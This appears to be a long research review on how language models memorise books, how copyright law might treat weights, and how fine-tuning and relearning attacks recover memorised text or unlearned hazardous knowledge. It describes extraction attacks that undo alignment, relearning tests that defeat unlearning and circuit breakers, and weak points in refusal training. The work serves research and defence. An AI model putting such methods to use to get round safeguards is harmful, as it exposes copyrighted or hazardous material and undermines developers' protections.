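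The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose a model recites a passage once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 outputs do not exist in the weights before they are generated, and it seems odd to say that only the infringing one does. But each of the others might have a probability of one in 100 million, so the memorised passage would be 100,000 times as probable as any of them. Beam search might then find it on the first attempt. The number of random attempts is therefore a poor measure of effort, and a court would have to decide which method of extraction counts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not a legal copy, even though the model has memorised it in the technical sense.

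If a court found copies in the weights, companies that publish their models would face more legal risk than those that keep them private, because each download would copy the memorised books again. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from one site in May 2025, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat published models more harshly, but think this result follows from the law as written.

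Safeguards could still help a developer whose model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat the copy as trivial if guardrails make it very hard to extract. They acknowledge that this would extend existing doctrine, and they cite research finding that defendants who call their copying trivial usually lose. A developer could also argue that a copy that never reaches users is fair use, for the same reasons that courts have found training to be fair use.

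Regulators also take a model's outputs into account. In its 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office wrote that the amount of protected material used in training may count less heavily against a developer if effective guardrails limit the model's ability to output it. The office also considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper say no case supports this. In Europe, companies that sign the copyright chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. They can meet this commitment even if the material remains in the model's weights.

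Fine-tuning complicates any rule based on ease of extraction, because a book may be hard to extract from the original model but easier to extract from a customer's fine-tuned version. Lemley and Cooper observe that the fine-tuned weights differ from those the public uses, which gives the developer an argument that the original model did not contain a copy in the legal sense. The copyright owner could reply that the text must have been in the original weights if the fine-tuning data did not include it, and that providers offer fine-tuning as an ordinary service.

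## Experiments in which fine-tuning brings memorised text back

If a model reproduces a novel only after fine-tuning on examples that contain none of it, the text must already have been in the weights. These experiments can show what text a model has stored and whether further training makes it easier to extract. It is hard to prove that the output is memorised, because a capable model can also produce a close imitation from a book's plot and style.

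### Early attacks and models trained to quote

In an early case, Nasr, Rando and colleagues found two ways to undo the alignment of commercial models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, one of which was fine-tuning, and recovered thousands of training examples (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025). Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr's own account, *Extracting (Even More) Training Data From Production Language Models* (2024), describes models producing text from news articles after fine-tuning. The researchers were deliberately attacking the models, so these results don't show what happens when a customer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose.

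Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) wanted models to recite more, because readers can check a word-for-word quotation against its source more easily than a paraphrase. In *Verifiable by Design*, they trained models to prefer answers that quoted more from trusted documents in the pretraining data. Quotation rose by up to 130%. It also rose on data outside the domain of the training examples, which suggests that the models had learned to quote more in general.

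That experiment rewarded quotation directly, which few companies would do. A company building a writing assistant is more likely to train a model on good prose so that it can write new prose.

### Training models to expand summaries

Liu and colleagues chose a task that such a company might use. They split books into passages and had GPT-4o summarise each passage in about half as many words, keeping the characters and the order of the sentences. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original passages. This training rewards a model for producing the exact words of the books in the fine-tuning data, but can't teach it the words of any other book.

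To test a fine-tuned model, the researchers gave it summaries from a book left out of its training and collected 100 outputs for each passage. The two main experiments covered 81 books by 47 authors. In the within-author experiment, they tested two books by each of 15 authors, each time using a model trained on that author's other books. The training sets ranged from 329 to 5,736 examples. In the cross-author experiment, they trained only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested on 51 books by 32 other writers, including Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Yuval Noah Harari.

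The cross-author experiment gives stronger evidence that the model had stored the text before fine-tuning. Books by one author can share text, for instance when a later collection reprints an early essay, so a model fine-tuned on one book might learn part of another. But a model can't learn a page of *The Handmaid's Tale* from Murakami's novels.

### How bmc@5 is calculated

The main results use book memorization coverage, or bmc@5. A program compares each output with the whole book and marks every word of the book that falls in a match of at least five consecutive words. It then unmarks any run of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, since the model may have copied those, and drops whatever is left of a match if it is shorter than five words. Finally, it pools the marks from all the outputs. If C_j is the set of word positions still marked for output j, and the book has N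 words, then

$$\text{bmc@5}=\frac{\left|\,C_1\cup C_2\cup\dots\cup C_J\,\right|}{N}$$

where J is the total number of outputs.

Suppose a book consists of this 20-word sentence: "The ferry left at dawn, and Marta stood on the wet deck watching the harbour lights go out behind her." The summary in the prompt reads, "At dawn a ferry carries Marta away. She is on the wet deck and sees the harbour lights go out."

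One output, "It was cold when Marta stood on the wet deck and lit a cigarette", matches six consecutive words of the book. Another, "She kept watching the harbour lights go out until morning", also matches six, but five of these, "the harbour lights go out", are in the summary, so the program unmarks them and drops the leftover "watching". That leaves six marked words out of 20, so bmc@5 is 30%.

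If the summary had described the lights in different words, bmc@5 would have been 60%. The two matches are adjacent in the book, so they would also have formed an unbroken block of 12 marked words, although neither output matched more than six words in a row. So neither high coverage nor a long block of marked words proves that the model ever wrote a long passage from the book. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the longest match within a single output.

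### How much text the models reproduced

Coverage averaged 35.24% in the within-author experiment and 48.54% in the cross-author one, and it reached 85–90% for some books. The two experiments tested different books, with *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *The Da Vinci Code* on the cross-author list, so the higher cross-author average doesn't mean that Murakami's books are better training data than an author's own. More popular books tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave results similar to those for models trained on Murakami.

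The table shows within-author results for GPT-4o. "Before" means the aligned model given the same kind of summary. According to Cooper, the longest match in one output is measured only against the passage summarised in the prompt.

| Test book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest match in one output, before | Longest match in one output, after | Matches over 20 words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
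| *Never Let Me Go* | 8.4% | 60.8% | 12 words | 225 words | 117 |
| *Conversations with Friends* | 12.4% | 45.1% | 13 words | 21 words | 1 |
| *Americanah* | 5.1% | 38.5% | 18 words | 212 words | 30 |
| *Atonement* | 4.9% | 31.1% | 13 words | 149 words | 29 |
| *The Corrections* | 5.5% | 26.3% | 18 words | 20 words | 0 |
| *On Chesil Beach* | 4.5% | 19.6% | 13 words | 33 words | 2 |

Coverage is a poor measure of how much the model recited in long passages. *Conversations with Friends* had higher coverage than *Americanah*, but its longest match was a tenth as long. Even with all the outputs pooled, its longest marked block was 53 words. Sally Rooney's plain dialogue may simply be easy to match five words at a time.

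In the cross-author coverage too, only 5.6% of the covered words lie in matches of 50 or more words. These matches make up about 2.7% of the books' text, which in a 100,000-word novel would be around 2,700 words, or nine pages. The share of covered words in such matches varies greatly between books, and for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o it is 68.9%. A 50-word threshold is somewhat stricter than the field's usual minimum of 50 tokens, so slightly more of the text would meet that standard.

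The researchers ran the aligned baseline in full only for GPT-4o, because of the cost. They say preliminary tests of Gemini and DeepSeek showed the same behaviour, but they calculated the published increases for both models from GPT-4o's baseline, so it is less certain how much fine-tuning changed each one.

Llama-3.1-405B allows a more direct comparison because Meta publishes both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues report coverage of 92.0% in the base model, 10.5% to 24.5% after Meta's instruction tuning, and 49.7% to 80.3% after their own fine-tuning. One would expect this pattern if instruction tuning had suppressed the text without removing it. The recovery was incomplete, which could mean that some of the text was gone or that this fine-tuning failed to recover it.

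### Murakami, Woolf and machine-written stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on any summaries and stories would have the same effect, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. They trained on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and, separately, on SimpleStories, a collection of machine-written stories. The Woolf novels brought out about as much of the test book's text as training on Murakami had, but SimpleStories brought out much less.

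The researchers attribute this to overlap with pretraining data. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in that data, unlike the machine-written stories, so fine-tuning on the novels may have restored the models' access to text they had already stored. The researchers cite Kotha and Liang (2026), who found that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning revived earlier knowledge even when the fine-tuning task was unrelated, and Borkar and colleagues (2025), who found a similar effect with data containing personal information.

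But Woolf and SimpleStories differ in much more than overlap. Woolf's sentences are longer and more varied, and a person wrote them for publication. Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on real literary prose may make a model better at turning a detailed summary into book-like wording, which would raise bmc@5 without the model recalling more text. To separate the explanations, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on novels from its pretraining data and another on similar novels published after that data was collected. If overlap is the cause, the copy fine-tuned on the older novels should reproduce far more long passages.

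*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that overlap with pretraining data affects how a model learns new passages during fine-tuning. The experiments used Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public pretraining data. Whether the model memorised a passage word for word depended more on repetition within the fine-tuning data. Among passages that the model learned in the same way, the memorised ones shared far more eight-token sequences with other fine-tuning examples. These results do not show that overlap helps a model recall a different book from its pretraining.

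Training on the machine-written stories also had a larger effect than Liu and colleagues first described. Their conference abstract reports "near-zero extraction" after this training, but Cooper points out that GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%. Cooper adds that the researchers can't treat 19.4% as almost nothing in a control while treating similar figures elsewhere as evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o's longest match in one output stayed at 18 words, so the stories may still have brought out little or no memorised text.

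The results for the other two models are harder to dismiss. After training on the machine-written stories, Gemini produced a 64-word match and 26 matches of more than 20 words, while DeepSeek produced a 90-word match and 11 of more than 20 words. The 64-word and 90-word matches are too long to be lucky guesses. Without full baselines for these models, it is unclear how much of this text they would have produced without the training. Even so, a company can't assume that synthetic training data will keep a model from reproducing text from novels.

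The results for Woolf and the stories fit the theory that a model infers its task from the prompt. Fine-tuning on real novels would make it more likely to treat a summary as a request for text from a published book, while fine-tuning on simple stories would make it more likely to write something new. If fine-tuning caused a general return to pretrained behaviour, the content of the data should matter much less. The long matches from Gemini and DeepSeek are also consistent with some return of this kind, and one test book isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

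### Cooper's objections

In September 2026, Cooper argued that the headline coverage figures don't validly measure memorisation. Five-word matches can occur by coincidence, and bmc@5 adds together every match from 100 outputs for each passage. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had coverage between 20% and 51% even though no single output contained a match longer than 20 words. The earlier version of the results also didn't break down matches by length, so readers couldn't tell how much of any coverage figure came from short ones.

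The prompts add to this problem because they come from the passages being tested. In the invented ferry example, the summary supplies "Marta" and "on the wet deck", so a model needs to add only "stood" to produce the matching words "Marta stood on the wet deck". The program still counts all six words, because the summary contains no five of them in a row. A model that had never seen the book could score well by putting words from the summary into natural sentences. Cooper adds that the released code for GPT-4o contained an instruction the researchers had not mentioned. The model had to use every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such reconstruction more likely.

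The cross-author design doesn't solve this. Training on Murakami rules out the fine-tuning data as the source of Atwood's words, but the test prompt still contains a detailed summary of Atwood's passage. Cooper says the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, to measure how much coverage a model can reach without memorisation.

Cooper also objects to the suggestion that people could use fine-tuned models instead of buying books. The full experiment produced more than 24,000 books' worth of text. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least about $11,500, or roughly $140 per test book, compared with around $300 for the fine-tuning. The matching fragments are also scattered through other text, possibly out of order. Someone would need the original book to write the summaries, pick out the fragments and arrange them.

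This convincingly answers the claim about substitutes. It could also matter in court if, as Lemley and Cooper expect, judges ask how easily a work can be extracted. But cost doesn't affect whether the text is in the weights. The argument also does little to reassure a company whose writing assistant copies a long passage by accident, since nobody is trying to recover a whole book. The published measures pool 100 outputs per passage, so they don't show how often a single output would contain such a passage.

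### Two controls in a revised version

Liu and colleagues first posted their results on March 24, 2026. Cooper's criticism quotes the phrase "near-zero extraction", which was no longer in the abstract by the September 9 revision. The revision also includes two controls that are directly relevant to Cooper's objections. Cooper discusses neither and says such checks are missing, so Liu and colleagues evidently added them after the version Cooper criticised. They cite some of Cooper's other work but not this criticism, and it is unclear whether they added the controls in response.

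As a control, the researchers estimated how much coverage arises by chance by pairing each of the 30 within-author test books with three unrelated books. Average coverage was 0.90% when they compared the paired books directly, and 11.10% when they compared a book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book. They argue that the averages in the main experiments, 35.24% and 48.54%, reflect real memorisation because they are much higher than these.

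The 11.10% figure shows that stock phrases alone can't account for average coverage of 48.54%, but it isn't the control that Cooper asked for. Suppose the program checks outputs about the ferry against an unrelated courtroom novel. The prompts don't describe that novel's setting, characters or order of events, so they can't help the model match it. But in the main experiments, every prompt describes the book being tested. The true false-positive rate could therefore be well above 11.10%, and subtracting 11.10 from 48.54 would not give the share of a book that the model had memorised.

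A new novel would be a better test because the model would still get a summary but could not have memorised the text. If fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 15% on such novels, memorisation would be the obvious explanation for most of the 48.54%. If it scored 40%, the average coverage figure would be almost no evidence of memorisation.

The same control also gives some support to Cooper's suggestion about literary style. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored below 11.10% on most of the 30 books, even though it had a summary of the book being tested. The fine-tuned models matched unrelated books at a higher rate than that. Part of the rise in coverage after fine-tuning therefore probably comes from prose that sounds more like a published book. The increase that Liu and colleagues report, by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15, includes the effect of this change in style.

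The other control tests whether more revealing summaries led to longer matches. For each passage and each fine-tuned model, the researchers found the longest match in any of the 100 outputs and compared its length with four measures of how much the summary revealed, such as the share of the passage's names and other content words that it contained. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.08, so passages with more revealing summaries did not have noticeably longer matches.

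That is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long matches. It is much weaker evidence about bmc@5, because the test used only the longest match for each passage. A six-word match assembled from a summary adds to coverage but seldom affects the longest match. All the summaries also followed the same instructions, so if they all helped the models about equally, the correlation would not show it.

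Some of the original results are better evidence against leakage than this control. The fine-tuned models often produced text from a different part of the book from the one summarised in the prompt. This was true of 39.9% of matches longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. A summary of one scene can hardly have supplied the exact wording of another. The reproduced passages were 4.4 times as likely as random ones to be in the tenth of the book most similar in meaning to the prompt. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that models store related passages close together. A simpler reading is that a summary can act as a cue for more than one passage.

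The agreement between the models is less persuasive. Coverage of individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher between each pair of models, and any two models largely covered the same words. The overlap between them was 90% to 97% of the overlap between two halves of one model's own outputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the three models memorised nearly identical parts of each book, probably because they trained on much of the same data. But all three models received the same summaries. If a phrase is easy to guess from a summary, all three might guess it, and bmc@5 would count this as shared memorisation. Strict tests without summaries have found much larger differences between models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of *The Alchemist*, while two other models of similar size had memorised little of it. Repeating the comparison with only long matches would show whether the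 agreement comes from shared memorisation.

### The long passages

The longest match in a single output was more than 460 words, which is too long to be a coincidence. At the usual rate of about four tokens for every three words, that is around 610 tokens. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce the passage only about once in 10²⁸ attempts, and the experiment generated roughly two million outputs per model. Cooper agrees that a summary could not supply even 200 consecutive words.

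DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 words, almost unchanged, from an essay on self-respect in Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. The summary it was given mentions a paper bag, *Wuthering Heights* and Helen Keller, but does not contain the sentences that connect them. GPT-4o's output for a dinner-party scene in *Americanah* combines imitation and recitation. It opens with invented guests and conversation, then follows a speech from the novel for about 200 words. A five-word measure counts both parts, but only the speech is strong evidence of memorisation.

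Google's recitation filter provides further evidence that doesn't depend on bmc@5. When Liu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Gemini, the service often returned an empty response, citing recitation as the reason and giving the book's title and the position of the text in it. This happened with *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens*, *Twilight* and many other books. Google has not said how long a match must be to trigger the filter, so the empty responses don't show how much text the model was about to produce.

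The models may have learned some of these passages from quotations on the web and others from complete copies of the books. The researchers searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest distinct passages recovered from each book. About 90% of the longest passages had no exact match. Many more turned up when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, but roughly 13% of the passages over 150 words were still missing. Of the 81 books, 80 were in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis.

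Before fine-tuning, the aligned GPT-4o's longest match with *Never Let Me Go* was 12 words. After training on Kazuo Ishiguro's other books, it was 225. Cross-author training also produced long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out text that a model already stores but did not previously produce when given the same kind of prompt. This conclusion does not depend on the coverage figures or on the disputed comparison between Woolf and the machine-written stories.

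It is less clear what the fine-tuning changed inside the model. In the published examples, aligned GPT-4o wrote new scenes instead of refusing, so there was no refusal to remove. The training may have weakened a learned tendency to paraphrase, or it may have taught the model to treat a summary as a cue for stored text. In the second case, the aligned model might also recite the passage if given a better prompt. The drop and recovery in Llama favour the view that assistant training had suppressed the text, but those results rely on bmc@5. A stronger test would count only matches of 50 or more words in the base model, the assistant and the fine-tuned version.

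## Relearning tests: was the material removed or only hidden?

Fine-tuning can recover text that a model's developer never tried to remove. Unlearning is an attempt to remove such text, and relearning tests check whether any of it remains for fine-tuning to recover.

### How a model can go silent without forgetting

Most unlearning is itself a kind of fine-tuning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by moving the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. To protect the model's other abilities, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep:

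$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each L on the right is the loss on a set of text, which is high when the model assigns that text a low probability, and α sets the balance between the two losses. Other methods train the model on wrong answers, or scramble its internal states when it processes the unwanted subject. All these methods reward a change in how the model handles particular inputs, without requiring that the information be removed from the weights.

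In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The model stopped giving an author's name when asked for it. But when the researchers supplied the answer's opening words, up to the point where the name belonged, it added the right name about 90% of the time. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock wording that leads up to the name, much as assistant training mostly changes the opening of a reply. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model's internal states. Unlearning hardly changed the states in the first two-thirds of the layers, and they diverged from the originals only near the output.

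### The logic of the test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine another world in which it dates from 1949, and a developer there who trains the same model on that world's texts. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

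$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero only when one quantity gives no clue to the other.

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model's weights still contain facts it was made to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger use an approximate test. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask about the rest. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the others. If the model then answers correctly about the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept them in its weights, because the new data did not contain them.

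The test needs a negative control, a model that never learned any of the facts, to confirm that training on T does not teach V. It also needs the original model, retrained in the same way, to show how well a model does if it has unlearned nothing. Deeb and Roger report the result as

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

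Many tests are less careful. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) retrains models on the unlearned data itself, including text from books, so the models may simply learn it again. Such a test can still be informative if a model that was never trained on the data is retrained in the same way. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes that comparison. After retraining on a tenth of the unlearned set, the model not previously trained on the set still reproduced the set's answers poorly, while the unlearned models recovered to differing degrees.

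### Recovery from independent facts

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on material it had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and questions on hazardous subjects. They applied three unlearning methods, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They then retrained it on 628 facts and asked multiple-choice questions about another 157. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. In one experiment, stronger unlearning cut accuracy on other material to 25%, but retraining still recovered the dates.

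Guessing inflates the recovery rate a little. With four options, random guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, roughly four-fifths of the way from 25% to 70%.

The results were different for facts that the researchers had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned it on random birthdays for invented people and then made it unlearn them. Retraining brought the birthdays back when the unlearning method was RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states. When the method was the combined objective above, or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate means almost nothing was recovered, since a model that had never seen them scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining.

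Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the unlearned birthdays did come back.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had good reason to think was still there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

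### Unlearned book text

Copyright disputes concern exact wording, which is harder to recover than the answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorised the text, then made it unlearn the excerpt. Next they trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 had written without using any text from the excerpt. When they gave the retrained model the first half of an 80-word passage, its continuation overlapped with the real second half much more than the unlearned model's had. Some continuations reproduced the book word for word.

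The experiment used only 15 passages, and the average overlap score mixes exact recitation with looser resemblance. The exact continuations are stronger evidence, because a model couldn't reproduce the novel's sentences from a list of facts about its characters. But the researchers had taught the model the excerpt by fine-tuning, so the result is weaker evidence about a novel memorised in pretraining. If Deeb and Roger are right that material learned through fine-tuning is easier to remove, a novel from pretraining may be harder to unlearn than this excerpt.

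Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner control with invented authors. They made a model unlearn the authors' books, then retrained it on text that mentioned one book by each. After 30 steps of retraining, it named other books by the same authors 40% of the time. A model trained only on the retraining text never named any of those other books.

They also tested how the strength of an association affects whether it returns after unlearning. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, and made it unlearn the pair. Then they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model always produced "Mark" again. It did so 23% of the time if the pair had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. If the same holds for prose, the much-quoted passages that models are most likely to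 memorise may also be the hardest to remove.

### How closely related must the new data be?

Deeb and Roger recovered facts by training on unrelated ones, but other researchers found that unrelated text recovered little or nothing. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia and retrained it on passages about Harry, passages about wizards and magic in general, or meaningless mock-Latin filler. The model recovered more of its original answers when the text was closer to the unlearned subject. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on a few related samples fully restored hazardous knowledge, while unrelated samples did not restore it.

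Yoon and colleagues dispute the importance of subject matter. The texts in *BLUR* differed in length, and one pass over a longer text involves more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the difference between texts disappeared. But taking the best result favours runs whose results merely fluctuate, so it may have hidden some real difference.

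Their own experiment tested whether retraining on the same subject or on similar wording brings back forgotten answers. They retrained one copy of the model that had unlearned ten authors on other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. They retrained another copy on requests for the full names of different authors, phrased almost exactly like the forgotten questions. After 23 steps, the copy trained on similar wording gave 80% of the forgotten names, and the copy trained on the same authors gave none. A model that had never learned about the ten authors gave none after either kind of training.

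| Study | Lost material | New training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Facts from pretraining | Independent facts from the same unlearned set | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues | "Mark" after "Anthony" | English text ending in "Anthony" | Returned 100% of the time |
| Hu and colleagues | "Mark" after "Anthony" | Women's names | Returned 20% of the time |
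| Hu and colleagues | "Mark" after "Anthony" | Gibberish | Returned 9% of the time |
| Hu and colleagues, *BLUR* | Harry Potter trivia | Passages about Harry | Overlap with original answers rose from 0.29 to 0.49 |
| Hu and colleagues, *BLUR* | Harry Potter trivia | Mock Latin | Overlap stayed at 0.29 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Names of invented authors | Similar wording, different authors | 80% of names returned |
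| Yoon and colleagues | Names of invented authors | Same authors, different questions | No names returned |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because "independent" and "related" describe different things. Deeb and Roger's facts are independent in content, since nobody could work out one date from another. But the facts were unlearned together and had a similar form, so unlearning may have suppressed them in the same way, and training on some could undo the suppression of them all. As with refusals, the effect of new training depends on how closely its gradients match those for the lost answers. Yoon and colleagues found that gradients matched much more closely for questions with similar wording than for questions about the same authors.

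Fine-tuning on completely unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning, according to work cited in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method withstood all the fine-tuning tests, which lasted 200 steps. The paper's own method held up best against general Wikipedia text but failed against documents on related subjects. How closely the data must resemble the unlearned material therefore depends on the unlearning method, and probably on how long the fine-tuning lasts.

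This makes screening difficult for a provider. A filter that rejects fine-tuning data about the forgotten subject would still accept harmless questions worded like the forgotten ones. Yoon and colleagues instead propose rephrasing each question in many ways before unlearning it. After 50 steps of unlearning this way, neither retraining on similar wording nor supplying the opening of the answer brought back any names. They tested this on question-and-answer data, so it may not work for a novel, where the developer wants to remove the wording itself.

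### Filtering the data and starting with fresh weights

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative of never training on the unwanted material by filtering text on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, many of them harmless, without a noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject, the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to the paper, earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

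Those 300 million tokens were about the missing subject, so the filtered models had to learn it as new material, without the head start that an unlearned model keeps. The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which ordinary customers are more likely to use. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal states on harmful subjects, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

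Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. In another team's models, filtering out toxic text did not consistently increase resistance to harmful fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. The exact text of a novel is precise in this sense, but a developer would have to remove quotations as well as complete copies, as the results for Phi 4 showed.

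Filtering also means training a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs less compute, starting with an experiment on why changing a model's outputs is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so testing their outputs could not have shown which one still held Korean.

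This suggests unlearning the material first and then training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model, a process called distillation. The fresh network learns what the unlearned model does but not what it hides. In some of the experiments, it relearned the lost ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of starting afresh:

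$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α, now a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. Raising α slows relearning but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering while using 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, it slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by almost 5% on average. The researchers attribute this drop to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

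Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested memorised books. Distillation has an obvious weakness with books, because if the unlearned model still reproduces a novel in response to some of the text used for distillation, the new network could learn the novel from that output.

### When nothing comes back

If a test recovers nothing, the tester may have used the wrong procedure, such as too many training steps or the wrong form of question. In the experiment with invented authors, Hu and colleagues' success rate fell from 40% after 30 steps to 20% after 60, and the overtrained model began to invent titles resembling those in the new data. They could easily recover knowledge from a model after RMU unlearning by using multiple-choice questions, but they could not get the model to complete sentences.

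Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts that are hidden separately, for example in different layers, because exposing some would leave the others hidden. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes a related failure in image classifiers. Standard retraining on a few examples did not restore a forgotten category, but a different procedure that also used a few examples did.

Some successful results come from very small tests. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that a method remained stable after one pass over 15 samples or three passes over five samples. This is little evidence of how the method would hold up if a customer fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples.

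### Different goals for refusals and copyright

Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so the relevant test for the bank question is whether the model keeps refusing. For the same reason, it is a poor substitute for unlearning. Yoon and colleagues trained models to decline questions about the ten authors, and these models stopped giving the names sooner than unlearned models did. But after a few steps of retraining on similar wording, the refusal-trained models gave nearly all of the names again, while the unlearned models gave fewer.

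Copyright unlearning does aim to remove the material. If a model reproduces a novel again after training on text that does not contain it, the unlearning failed, even if the model reliably withheld the novel before. A rights holder might also argue in court that the Munich judges' reasoning about lyrics applies to a novel that can be recovered by brief retraining.

A provider that keeps control of the weights has a partial remedy, which is to reapply the unlearning update after fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that this suppressed hazardous knowledge again, even in models that had just trained on the forgotten material. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this to copies that others have downloaded and fine-tuned.

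## Does damage to one safeguard spread to others?

To answer this directly, a researcher would make several copies of one aligned model and fine-tune each on a different kind of data, such as general instructions, maths problems, customer support, novels or code. Each copy would then face the same tests, covering harmful requests, private information, and memorised books, lyrics, news and code. The results would fill a grid with a row for each kind of training data and a column for each type of content. If safeguard j works with probability s₀ⱼ in the original model and sᵢⱼ after training on data i, the damage in that cell is

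$$D_{ij}=\ln\frac{s_{0j}}{1-s_{0j}}-\ln\frac{s_{ij}}{1-s_{ij}}$$

Measuring damage in log-odds puts strong and weak safeguards on the same scale. If damage spread from one safeguard to another, it would appear in columns unrelated to the row's training data. If two columns rose and fell together from row to row, the two safeguards would probably share a mechanism.

No published study appears to have filled in this whole grid. None seems to have compared even the two most important columns, harmful compliance and the recitation of text that researchers have confirmed a model memorised, in the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence comes from studies that cover parts of the grid.

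### Privacy losses with refusals intact

The clearest example so far of safeguards failing separately involves privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studied contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether sharing a piece of information suits the situation. In one scenario, a bank manager asks an AI assistant to send his son insights on savings growth for a school project. The manager's notes include a customer's surprisingly large balance, which the assistant should leave out.

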